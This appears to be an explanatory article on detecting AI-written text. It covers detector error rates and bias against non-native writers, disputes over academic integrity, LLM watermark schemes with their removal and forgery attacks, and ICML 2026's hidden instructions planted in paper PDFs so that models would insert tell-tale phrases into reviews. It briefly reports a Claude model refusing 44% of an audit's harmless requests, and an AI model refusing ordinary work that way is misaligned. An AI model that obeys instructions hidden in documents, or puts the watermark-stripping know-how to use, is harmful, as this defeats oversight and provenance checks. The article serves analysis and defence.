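Training on every version doesn't fully solve the problem. When the researchers counted a flag from any of 23 specialised classifiers, they caught nearly all the AI text but also flagged about 12% of human abstracts. A single classifier trained on all 23 versions kept false flags below 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

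Pangram's makers evidently chose to protect honest writers. The detector flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, a false positive rate of 0.02%, but its miss rate ranged from 6.5% on GPT-5's rewrites to 79.8% on Muse-Glimmer's. A flag can be strong evidence even when the detector misses most AI text. On Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, a flag multiplies the odds of AI use by about 1,000, or by about 180 if the true false positive rate is 0.11%, the top of the 95% confidence interval. A "human" verdict reduces those odds by only about a fifth, so it can't clear a student's name.

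Those figures are for a version of Pangram that the company retired on 30 September 2026. A university that relies on a published accuracy figure may therefore be using a different version of the detector from the one tested, on text from models that the test didn't include.

### Whose honest writing gets flagged

The strongest evidence of bias dates from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven detectors on essays by native and non-native English writers. Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* reports that the detectors misclassified over 61% of the non-native writers' essays as AI-generated but were close to perfect on the native writers' essays. According to Aformeziem, this is because people writing in a second language tend to use shorter sentences and a narrower vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable.

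The later tests of Pangram and GPTZero make errors on that scale unlikely for the best current detectors, at least on polished academic prose. Suppose non-native writers produced 5% of the 5,000 PNAS abstracts and received every false flag. Even if Pangram's true overall false positive rate were 0.11%, it would flag only 2.2% of their abstracts, far below 61%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* also found low false positive rates for plain "AI" labels, and admissions essays are closer to student coursework than PNAS abstracts are.

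But neither result measures the false positive rate for students still learning English. Scientific abstracts go through editing before publication, and a low average over all applicants can hide a high rate in a small group. Other detectors may do far worse, since *Style as a Confound* found false positive rates of nearly 100% for some.

Nearly all the reassuring figures also come from text that predates ChatGPT, because that is the only text researchers can be sure people wrote. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 15% of published abstracts from 2023–25 and GPTZero flagged 9%. Pangram's rate was 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Some of the flagged authors probably used AI. Others may write in a style that detectors associate with AI, since abstracts with longer words and more academic vocabulary tended to score higher. The data can't be used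 to tell the two groups apart.

### Two disputes

Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after working on it with a tutor from the university's support programme. Turnitin's detector gave it an AI score of 100%. His professor gave it a zero and reported him, noting that Newby denied using AI to write it but said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which gave a 0% chance that AI had written it. The university's academic integrity officer held him responsible, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop, then rejected his appeal.

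In January 2026 the judge in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) annulled the finding and ordered the university to expunge it. In the judge's view, the professor had undermined the accusation by emailing Newby that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision. The judge's other reasons were that Adelphi had denied Newby an adviser and ignored the contrary detector results, and that the officer who made the decision also handled the appeal. In court papers quoted by Newsday, the university called Turnitin "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and pointed out that the professor had also considered the essay's content.

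CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found Newby had not used AI, but the court's decision contains no such finding and does not rule on Turnitin's accuracy. The contrary detector results may also have been weak evidence, because a "human" result means little if the detector misses a lot of AI text. Adelphi's mistake was not considering them, because its own rules required it to weigh the relevant information.

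*AI and academic misconduct* (2025), published by the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, summarises a complaint by an autistic student who had received zero for an essay. The university's software had flagged an earlier essay by the same student, and the university had accepted that no AI was involved in that one. The student argued that the software was biased against their writing style, which is what one would expect if false flags cluster on particular writers. The OIA upheld the complaint because the university hadn't properly considered the student's plans and notes and hadn't shared some of the other essays it used for comparison. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

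In another case, a university recorded that an international student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA read the transcript and found that the student had only described searching Google for synonyms. The university had also never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The complaint succeeded only in part, because the evidence supported a separate finding that the student had received too much help from another person. The OIA rejected a complaint from another student, who had told examiners outright that AI helped write a dissertation but had not declared it on the form.

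### What a score can prove about one student

The strength of a flag as evidence depends first on how often the detector flags honest work by people who write like the accused. Turnitin figures reported by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) put 10% of Australian submissions at more than 80% AI-written. That figure can stand in for a base rate, though it comes from a detector and so includes its errors. For a detector that catches 80% of AI essays and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest essays by similar writers, about 99% of flags on that group are correct. If it wrongly flags 10% of those honest essays, the share of correct flags drops to 47%. At 60%, roughly the rate Liang and colleagues found for non-native writers, it drops to 13%. A university can't get this false-flag rate from the report it receives or from a vendor's average.

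Even a reliable flag doesn't show how the student used the model or whether the course allowed it. Turnitin's score estimates how much of the text is AI-written, so a score of 100% doesn't mean the student certainly cheated.

Flags from an AI detector led to misconduct accusations at Australian Catholic University. *AI in academic investigations*, by the Australian law firm MinterEllison, puts the number of students implicated at nearly 6,000, a figure the university disputes. The university told the Australian broadcaster ABC that it had dismissed about a quarter of all misconduct referrals after investigation, and that it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence (RNZ, 2025). Dismissal doesn't prove that a student was innocent, but the students in that quarter had to go through an investigation.

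According to Aformeziem, the University of Waterloo switched off Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025 because it considered the tool unreliable and wanted to avoid accusing honest students, and Curtin University did the same in January 2026. CAQA's *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm* describes how Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, has stressed the limits of detection and the need to reform assessment. The OIA's *Casework note* doesn't tell universities to abandon detectors, but it puts the burden of proof on the university, which should show the student the detector's report and weigh it against other evidence.

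Evidence beyond a detector score has to connect the student to the text. Invented references are more specific than a score because anyone can check whether a source exists, and citing one that doesn't may itself break the rules. Ali's *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* reports that a Dubai court cited fabricated references when it upheld a student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis. But invented references don't settle every case. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) reports that the Dutch Council of State cleared one student of fraud even though the thesis contained material that AI had made up, while two other students lost their cases. In an English case, a postgraduate blamed false references on poor record-keeping and produced the correct sources and earlier drafts. The university agreed to reconsider after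 the OIA questioned whether it had engaged with that evidence.

Drafts and notes can show how an essay developed, and typing logs can add detail. A university can also question the student in an oral exam, or viva. The OIA advises examiners to ask how the student prepared the work and to allow for how long ago it was done. In one case, examiners decided from a viva alone that a student hadn't written the coursework. The student said too much time had passed to remember it well. The OIA upheld the student's complaint, partly because the examiners had tested knowledge of the subject without asking how the student had done the assignment.

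## Watermarks that model makers put into text

An AI-text detector has to learn how a model's style differs from a person's, and that difference can change with every new model. A model's maker can avoid this problem by adding a hidden pattern to the text. A language model usually has several acceptable next words and picks one at random. The maker can tie that random choice to a secret key, so that readers notice nothing but anyone who holds the key can test for the pattern. Google marks Gemini's text this way with SynthID-Text, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind. Claude models released since 2 August 2026 carry a version of the same watermark, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The test is easiest to understand in an older, simpler scheme called the green list.

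### The green list

Before choosing each token, a model scores every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely to be chosen. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes how green-list software changes those scores. The software feeds the last few tokens and the key into a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. It uses that output to mark part of the vocabulary, say half, as green. The green tokens change at every step because the preceding tokens do. The software adds a fixed bonus δ to the score of every green token, and the model then draws its next token as usual.

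The bonus multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" fit a sentence equally well and only "overcast" is green. With δ = 1, the model picks "overcast" 73% of the time instead of 50%. After "2 + 2 =" the bonus changes almost nothing, because "4" is already far more likely than any other token.

To test a text, the key holder recomputes the colours and counts the green tokens, which requires neither the model nor the prompt. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green and the text has T tokens, s of them green, then

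z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

In a 200-word text, counting each word as one token and with half the vocabulary green, a writer who doesn't know the key should use about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1. A count of 130 gives a z-score of 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high by chance, which is about as rare as the result FIDE requires in online chess.

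The formula assumes that each token's colour is independent of the others. Repeated phrases break that assumption because their words get the same colours each time, so a well-designed detector counts each phrase only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that z-scores produce more false positives in practice than the formula predicts. An exact binomial test avoids these extra false positives if the software colours each token independently.

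### SynthID-Text's tournament

A green list pushes the model towards some words and away from others, which can make the text worse. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls proposing an alternative at OpenAI in 2022. His method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and uses the key only to make the random draw that picks each word.

SynthID-Text follows the same principle, using a tournament between candidate words. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with three rounds. The software uses the key and the last four tokens to assign every word three numbers, each 0 or 1. The model draws eight candidates as usual, so a likely word can appear several times. The software pairs the candidates at random, and the word with the higher first number in each pair advances,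 with ties broken at random. The second round compares the four winners by their second numbers, and the third compares the remaining two by their third numbers. The final winner becomes the next word.

Suppose again that "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, and that the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0. In a tournament with one round and two candidates, "grey" wins only if both candidates are "grey", which happens 25% of the time, so "overcast" wins the other 75%. When the preceding words are different, the key is just as likely to give "grey" the 1 and "overcast" the 0, so on average each word still comes up 50% of the time.

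To detect the mark, the key holder averages the 0s and 1s assigned to the words in the text. Unmarked text should average 0.5. When two words are equally likely, the winner of a single round averages 0.625. Over 200 such choices, that gives about 125 ones instead of the 100 expected by chance, a z-score of 3.5. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Each round adds evidence but uses up some of the randomness, so later rounds add less.

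The paper's live test covered nearly 20 million Gemini responses. Google gave some users a model that watermarked its text and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with everyone else's. The ratings did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that the mark doesn't make the text worse, but ratings don't measure how often a detector finds it. In separate tests on several models, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than the best comparable watermarks. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a newer rival, still treats SynthID-Text as the state of the art for its type.

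### What a mark can prove

A watermark's false positive rate depends on the key and the threshold. Apart from the effect of repeated phrases, a person who writes short sentences with a narrow vocabulary is no more likely to match a secret key than a novelist is. Watermarks therefore avoid the main unfairness of detectors that measure how predictable a text is. The maker can make false flags as rare as it likes by raising the threshold. In the green-list example, requiring 134 green words instead of 130 cuts the chance of a false flag to about one in a million.

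Companies' published figures use much looser thresholds. OpenAI introduced a watermark called textGrain in October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false positive rate of 1%. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the other watermarks it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no comparative figures. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports detection rates of 91–95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If 1% of essays came from a marked model, a textGrain flag on a 400-token passage would be correct about half the time, and a flag from Mistral's detector about 90% of the time.

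Even a correct flag can lead to a wrong accusation, because the mark shows only that a model chose many of the words. Anthropic says a watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word, so an essay that a student wrote in Polish and had Claude translate looks the same as one Claude wrote. CEPA, a think tank, gives similar warnings about reports, manuscripts and cover letters.

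Light proofreading is less likely to leave a detectable watermark, because the mark can sit only in Claude's corrections to grammar and punctuation, which may be too few for a detector to register. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office could still end up with a marked press release after using Claude to clean up its own draft.

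### Short, predictable and reworded text

The z-score grows only with the square root of the text's length. If 65% of the words are green, 200 words give a z-score of 4.2, but 50 words give only 2.1. About one unmarked text in 50 would reach 2.1 by chance.

Predictable text is also hard to mark. If only one word fits, every candidate in the tournament is the same word, so the key cannot affect the result. OpenAI found substantially lower detection rates for mathematics than for psychology. Anthropic says code generally carries less of the mark than prose, but Aaronson thinks most code leaves plenty of choice, for example in variable names. Dathathri and colleagues note that the next word tends to be more predictable in more advanced models, so better models may leave weaker marks.

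Rewording damages a watermark the most. In SynthID-Text, a word's numbers depend on the four tokens before it, so replacing one word removes the evidence at five positions. If someone replaces 10% of the words at random, about 59% of positions (0.9^5) keep both their own word and the four before it. Replacing 25% leaves about 24% of positions intact.

OpenAI's own tests of textGrain show a similar decline. The figures for edited text come from 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. The last two columns follow from the detection rates and the 1% false positive rate.

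| Passage | Mark found | Finding it multiplies the odds by | Not finding it multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | about 80% | 80 | 0.2 |
| 400 tokens, unedited | 92–95% | 92–95 | 0.05–0.08 |
| 400 tokens, 10% of words replaced | 66% | 66 | 0.34 |
| 400 tokens, 25% of words replaced | 17% | 17 | 0.84 |

These are the odds that the marked model produced the passage. A 400-token passage is about 300 words, so a student would have to change about 75 of them to reach the last row. That is tedious by hand, but another model can do it in seconds. Aaronson says removing the mark takes a little extra work, such as translating the text into French and back. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the mark and a complete rewrite to remove it. Xiang Li, the first author of the textGrain paper, told 樊's newspaper that a watermark can serve as a lead but cannot show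 how much of a text AI wrote.

### Unmarked models and forged marks

A cheat can also use a model that has no watermark. The makers of open-weight models publish the trained model, and whoever runs it controls how it picks each word and can leave out the watermarking step. Christ, Gunn and colleagues propose a watermark designed for such models in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, but a publisher would have to choose to include it.

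Each maker also has its own key. A test with Anthropic's key can't identify Gemini's text, so a university would have to run several detectors on every essay, and each additional detector would increase the chance of a false flag.

Forgery creates the opposite problem by putting a mark on text that the marked model never produced. An attacker can train a second model on a marked model's output until it learns to reproduce the pattern. *DITTO* (2025) found this highly effective against both green lists and SynthID-Text. A simpler way to incriminate someone is to have a marked model rewrite their honest draft. To frame a student this way, the forger would still have to get the altered version submitted in the student's name. The risk is greater for documents that circulate in copies, such as a leaked memo.

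### Can a watermark be impossible to remove?

Aaronson cites a result by Boaz Barak and colleagues suggesting that, under plausible assumptions, no text watermark can be foolproof. An attacker could make a small random change to a marked text, keep the change if the text is still as good, and repeat this many times. Eventually the text would be close to a random pick from all the good answers to the same prompt, whatever the starting text was. A detector that still flagged it would also have to flag a large share of all good answers, including unmarked ones, so it would produce too many false positives to be useful.

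The argument assumes that the attacker can tell when a change has made the text worse. Judging text is usually easier than writing it, so an attacker with a weaker, unmarked model may be able to do this. The argument also assumes that a series of small changes can turn any good answer into almost any other without producing bad ones along the way. That seems plausible for an essay on Kant. It is less plausible for a mathematical proof, where most small changes introduce an error, but a proof also leaves little room for a watermark.

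The argument doesn't depend on how the maker inserts the mark, so it also covers what Aaronson calls semantic watermarking, which marks the underlying concepts instead of the words. He expects this to make removal a lot harder, though without any theoretical guarantee. Removal may take many steps, and a watermark can still reveal AI use by people who don't try to remove it, probably including many students who paste in a chatbot's answer.

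### Why OpenAI held its watermark back

OpenAI had a working watermark years before it used one. Aaronson's colleague Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested the 2022 scheme, but the company's leaders decided not to deploy it. According to Aaronson, they worried mostly that customers would dislike the idea and switch to a competitor that didn't use a watermark.

OpenAI's surveys gave that worry some support. A press report quoted in Willison (2024) cites internal documents showing that people worldwide favoured an AI detection tool by four to one in an April 2023 survey. Among ChatGPT users, however, 69% believed that cheating detection would lead to false accusations. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

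In public, OpenAI gave other reasons. A spokesperson quoted by BTW Media in 2024 said that bad actors might get around the watermark and that it could disproportionately affect groups such as non-English speakers. The company worried that a watermark might discourage people from using AI to help them write in a second language. This differs from the problem of detectors falsely flagging non-native writers. The concern is reasonable, because a university might draw the wrong conclusion from a watermark correctly detected in a translated essay.

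The commercial objection would be much weaker if every maker had to watermark its text. Aaronson had hoped that California would require this, but OpenAI announced its first text watermark in response to EU law.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to make its output identifiable by machine. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) confirms that this includes text, though very short text is exempt, according to Information Age. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, a deadline that has now passed.

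The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, sets out how providers can comply. It is voluntary, and its commitments cover both marking and detecting text. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the code has been formally judged adequate. Anthropic counts around 190 signatories, and Information Age lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that have agreed to it.

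These duties fall on the companies that make the models. People who use AI text have a much narrower duty to disclose it, which generally applies only to text published to inform people about certain matters of public interest, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Even then, the duty doesn't apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. It also doesn't cover an essay handed in to a tutor, so the Act leaves the university to decide whether the student must declare AI use.

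California's AI Transparency Act, whose rules took effect in the same week as the EU's, doesn't help with essays either. Aaronson notes that its watermarking requirement covers audiovisual content and exempts text.

Companies also differ in where they mark text. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way yet to limit the mark to one region. OpenAI said in October that it would mark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers elsewhere can switch the mark on for their own products. An essay that a student in New York generates with ChatGPT therefore has no mark by default.

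### Who can run the test

Most schools can't test for any of these marks. Google heavily restricts access to its detector. OpenAI lets the public check images and audio, but only approved researchers and expert organisations can check text. OpenAI's document *EU AI Act* invites organisations with a "qualifying use case" to apply, and a university might qualify. Anthropic promised a detection tool in August 2026, but it was not available for *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), an audit published that November.

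Desyatirikov tried to determine from the outside whether Claude's text was watermarked. In the basic test, a model copies a sentence that ends in a row of identical digits and then names one of four fruits. If a watermark is active, the digits should consistently push the model towards particular fruits. The test detected the watermark in a small open model with SynthID-Text installed, but ten versions of it found none in Claude Fable 5.1, whose text Anthropic says is watermarked.

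One possible explanation is that SynthID-Text leaves out the mark when the same few tokens have occurred before. If the software also counts tokens in the prompt, copying digits from the prompt turns off the mark in the text being tested. Desyatirikov showed that this could happen on the open model but couldn't tell whether it happened in Claude.

A redesigned test found a strong effect in Fable and almost none in two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some digits more often than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked open model also showed an effect of about the same size. Anthropic later listed those two Claude models as marked, and one of them began to show the effect without refusing any requests. That makes a watermark the most likely explanation for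 the effect in Fable.

A court could ask a maker to test a disputed document. For the judge to weigh a positive result, the maker would have to disclose its threshold and how often the detector flags unmarked text of that length. The accused could not repeat the test without the key. Cryptographers have designed watermarks that anyone can check without secret information, but SynthID-Text requires a secret key. For now, when colleagues ask how to tell whether students are cheating with AI, Aaronson mostly sends them to Pangram.

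## Peer review at ICML 2026: hidden instructions that exposed AI use

In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had 24,661 submissions and nearly 18,000 reviewers, used the submitted papers to catch reviewers who had a model write their reviews. This was possible because the conference controls the paper under review, and a reviewer has to show the model that paper to get a review from it. A university that suspects an essay often has little to examine besides the essay.

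### Two policies

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. For the 2026 conference, its organisers surveyed past reviewers, found them divided, and adopted both a complete ban and a more permissive rule. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of the 74 people who answered one survey strongly preferred the ban, and about 30% strongly preferred the more permissive rule.

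Policy A prohibited AI at every stage, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spell checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand the paper, explore related work and polish their own text. They could not delegate judgment, so they could not ask a model for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, an outline of the review or questions for the authors.

Authors could require that their paper be reviewed under Policy A, and they did so for 29% of main-track papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include several of the organisers, reports that 16% of reviewers preferred Policy A, 34% preferred Policy B and half would accept either. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) reports that the organisers assigned Policy A only to people who had chosen it or accepted either. The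 choice was not completely free, because authors who wanted their own paper reviewed under Policy A had to be willing to review under it too. Another 486 reviewers, whom ICML recruited late, had to follow Policy A. Even so, nearly everyone under the ban had agreed to it.

### Two random phrases per paper

The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. In each PDF they hid an instruction, invisible to human readers, telling any model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF and pasted in the model's answer would therefore submit a review containing both phrases. Software searched the reviews for them, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it. The organisers call this a watermark, but it doesn't require the model maker's cooperation, unlike watermarks that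 makers build into their models' output.

The list contains 170,000 × 169,999 / 2, or about 14.4 billion, possible pairs. If an honest review happens to contain exactly two phrases from the list, the chance that they are the pair drawn for that paper is less than one in ten billion. A review with more phrases from the list contains more pairs, and reviewers wrote about 53,000 reviews under Policy A. The organisers put the probability of falsely flagging even one of these at 0.0001. That is roughly what one would expect if each honest review contained eight phrases from the list, which make 28 pairs:

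53,000 × 28 / 14.4 billion ≈ 0.0001

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Its guarantee doesn't depend on how people write, because the organisers draw the phrases at random. Someone whose ordinary prose resembles a model's is therefore no more likely to be flagged than anyone else who uses as many phrases from the list.

The list has to be long. Rao and colleagues also tried drawing one technical term per paper from a list of 1,000. When they checked old reviews from another AI conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), nearly every review contained at least one of the terms, and about 0.4% contained the one drawn for it. At that rate, ICML would have falsely flagged about 200 reviews. An invented citation worked much better because it could be drawn from about 110,000 combinations of surname and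 year, and it produced no false flags in about 38,000 old reviews. When the instruction was in white text, models included the citation 98.6% of the time on average, and it usually remained after a second model reworded the review.

### What the organisers found

The check identified 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. That is about 1% of all reviews and 1.5% of those written under Policy A. The organisers deleted them. They also removed 51 reviewers from the pool, along with all their reviews, because the check had flagged more than half of each person's reviews.

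The heaviest penalty was the rejection of the reviewers' own papers. Each ICML submission has to nominate one of its authors as a "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other papers in return. The organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their reciprocal reviewers had broken the ban. Those papers belonged to 398 of the 506 reviewers. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

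### Why 795 is a lower bound

In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. At a rate of exactly 80%, the 795 flagged reviews would imply that a model wrote about 1,000, even if every violator had uploaded the unaltered PDF and pasted in the answer unchanged. A reviewer could also avoid detection by deleting the phrases, copying only part of the paper into a chatbot, or reading the model's opinion and retyping it.

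Kim and colleagues also measured AI use in two other ways. They surveyed reviewers anonymously in July 2026, after the review process ended, and ran samples of reviews through the AI-text detector Pangram.

| | Policy A (no AI) | Policy B (limited AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing the hidden phrases | about 1.5% | about 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who said they had used AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
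| Reviews that Pangram classed as human-written, from reviewers assigned a policy at random | 48% | 35% |

The Policy B column shows that only 2.9% of reviews contained the hidden phrases, even though these reviewers could upload papers to a suitable model and nearly all of those surveyed had used one. The absence of the phrases is therefore almost no evidence that a reviewer worked without AI. A match is excellent evidence that a model helped write the review, but ICML took no action on the Policy B matches because they didn't show that the reviewer had gone beyond the permitted uses.

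The survey excluded known violators, so the 22.5% of Policy A respondents who admitted using AI were people the organisers had not caught. By comparison, the 506 flagged reviewers were less than 5% of everyone working under the ban. The survey estimate is imprecise because only 1,486 people answered and highly rated reviewers were overrepresented, but correcting for reviewers' ratings barely changed the result.

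The Pangram figure is harder to interpret because the remaining 52% includes reviews that Pangram labeled "mixed", and the detector often flags a person's own draft after a model has polished it. Some of that polishing may have come from grammar checkers that the policy tolerated. The figure therefore doesn't mean that half the reviewers broke the ban, but both measures suggest that the hidden phrases missed most violations.

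### Objections

The organisers concede that the method was public for almost the whole review period and is easy to evade. They say it may catch only the most careless reviewers, who paste in a model's output without editing it. Some survey respondents praised the check but called it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could avoid it. Publicity is a good reason to expect more misses, but it doesn't make the flags less reliable, since knowing about the check doesn't help an honest reviewer guess the two phrases.

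Another conference could lose that reliability by copying the method carelessly. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid instructions in its papers in 2026. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the AI researcher Sara Atito recalls finding the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If the prompts also contained the same phrases, ICML's calculation wouldn't apply to NeurIPS, because it requires phrases to be chosen at random for each paper. A person might also easily write one of the article's example phrases, "The claims of the paper".

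Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for NeurIPS, objects that setting a trap presumes bad faith and damages the trust that reviewing relies on. A trap also misled him. He saw the hidden text after converting a PDF to Word, assumed that the authors had planted it to get a favorable review, and rejected the paper, then reversed his decision after finding similar text in a second paper. Nihar Shah, who was ICML's scientific integrity chair and helped develop the method, replies that researchers gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI-generated text. The charge of bad faith is also weaker at ICML because its reviewers had a choice of policy and most of those under the ban had agreed to it.

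The punishment of co-authors is harder to defend. When a reciprocal reviewer broke the ban, their co-authors on the paper they were the designated reviewer for lost the submission too. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the rejection of every paper a violator has co-authored, and Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues had warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that a reviewer who fails in their duties could lose all their papers. The organisers rejected only the papers for which the violator was the reciprocal reviewer.

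A warning lets co-authors nominate someone they trust, but it doesn't let them supervise that person. ICML showed each reviewer's assigned policy only to that reviewer, so co-authors might not have known that the ban applied. The penalty was also uneven, since a flagged reviewer with no paper at stake lost much less than one whose team had a submission rejected. But losing a paper is one of the few penalties a volunteer reviewer is likely to fear.

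The remaining objection is that a reviewer can use AI without delegating judgment to it. A reviewer might read the paper, decide that the experiments are too weak, and then ask a model that has the PDF to improve the wording. If the model inserts the phrases, the organisers will flag a review whose verdict is the reviewer's own. The organisers reply that they are finding only that the reviewer used a model after agreeing not to, and are not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions. That finding is enough to enforce Policy A, which banned all AI use.

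Hidden instructions would not be enough to enforce Policy B, which forbids letting a model judge the paper. If a reviewer gets a verdict from a model and writes it up in their own words, the review contains no hidden phrase or machine-written prose for a detector to find. In the survey, 36.5% of Policy B reviewers admitted at least one forbidden use, and 14.8% said they had used a model to identify strengths or weaknesses. Respondents often blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what the policy allowed.

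### Whether the ban changed the outcome

ICML also ran a randomised experiment on papers whose authors allowed Policy B, switching 1,686 of them to Policy A and leaving 15,191 under Policy B. Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in the results. ICML accepted 27.0% of the switched papers and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews of the papers left under Policy B were about 7% longer. The area chairs, who oversee each paper's review, rated those reviews very slightly higher, apparently in part because they were longer.

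The organisers also randomly assigned one of the two policies to 1,920 reviewers who had accepted either policy. They could then compare reviews of the same paper for the 940 papers that had at least one of these reviewers under each policy. The Policy B reviewers again wrote slightly more but gave nearly identical scores (a difference of 0.002 points, 95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). In this comparison, the area chairs' quality ratings didn't differ either.

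This is good evidence that the choice between these two policies hardly affected which papers ICML accepted. It is much weaker evidence that AI-written reviews give the same scores as human ones, because many reviewers ignored the ban. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, the share of reviews that Pangram classed as human-written differed by only 13 percentage points between the policies. If AI made those additional reviews more generous and the policy affected scores in no other way, each could have been about half a point too high (0.071 / 0.13 ≈ 0.55) and the resulting difference between the policies would still fall within the confidence interval.

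A ban may not improve the reviews either. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. If the aim is to give authors the best feedback, this is a strong argument against the ban. But some of the reviewers who avoided AI told Kim and colleagues that peers should do the judging no matter how capable AI models become.

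### Disclosure at ICLR 2026

ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI in 2026, but it required both authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for what the model produced. Having a model write the whole review could still violate the conference's code of ethics.

After ICLR's reviews appeared in November 2025, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected that some of those he had received were AI-generated. They were unusually wordy and asked for non-standard statistical analyses, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*. He offered a reward to anyone who would scan the submissions, and Pangram Labs, which makes an AI-text detector, took up the offer. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the company classified 15,899 of roughly 75,800 reviews as fully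 AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

Pangram's classifier sorts text into five levels, from fully human through three degrees of AI editing to fully AI-generated. As a control, the company ran it on ICLR's 2022 reviews, and it classed none as fully AI-generated and about 1 in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited. Pangram sells the detector, so it has an interest in the result, but false positives on ordinary human writing are very unlikely to explain a figure of 21%. The control can't show how well the classifier distinguishes a fully generated review from a person's notes expanded by a model, because reviews from 2022 would contain few examples of either. The estimate also doesn't separate disclosed from undisclosed AI use, so it doesn't measure how many reviewers broke the rules.

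Emi found that reviewers gave higher scores in reviews with more AI involvement, and concluded that they were outsourcing their judgment as well as their writing. That may be true, but the scores might also be higher because reviewers who put in little effort both use AI more and are more lenient. ICML's experiment can't settle the question because it couldn't rule out a half-point difference in scores.

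ICLR used detectors only to decide which reviews its area chairs should examine. It said it would act only on concrete evidence, such as invented references or false claims, and that it could reject the papers of reviewers who submitted such reviews. This protects honest reviewers from a detector's mistakes, but an undisclosed AI review with no obvious errors is likely to go unpunished.

ICLR has since begun asking reviewers for their initial, unpolished report and the prompts they gave any model that polished it. Organisers can compare this report with the final review to see whether the verdict changed during "polishing", and can treat a substantial mismatch as misrepresentation. The comparison can't show that reviewers wrote the initial report themselves, so ICLR also forbids using AI to write it and reserves the right to check it with a detector.

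## Typing records as proof of authorship

ICLR has to trust its reviewers to write an honest first draft and keep it. Writing software can save a drafting history automatically, and several products now offer that history as evidence that a person wrote the text.

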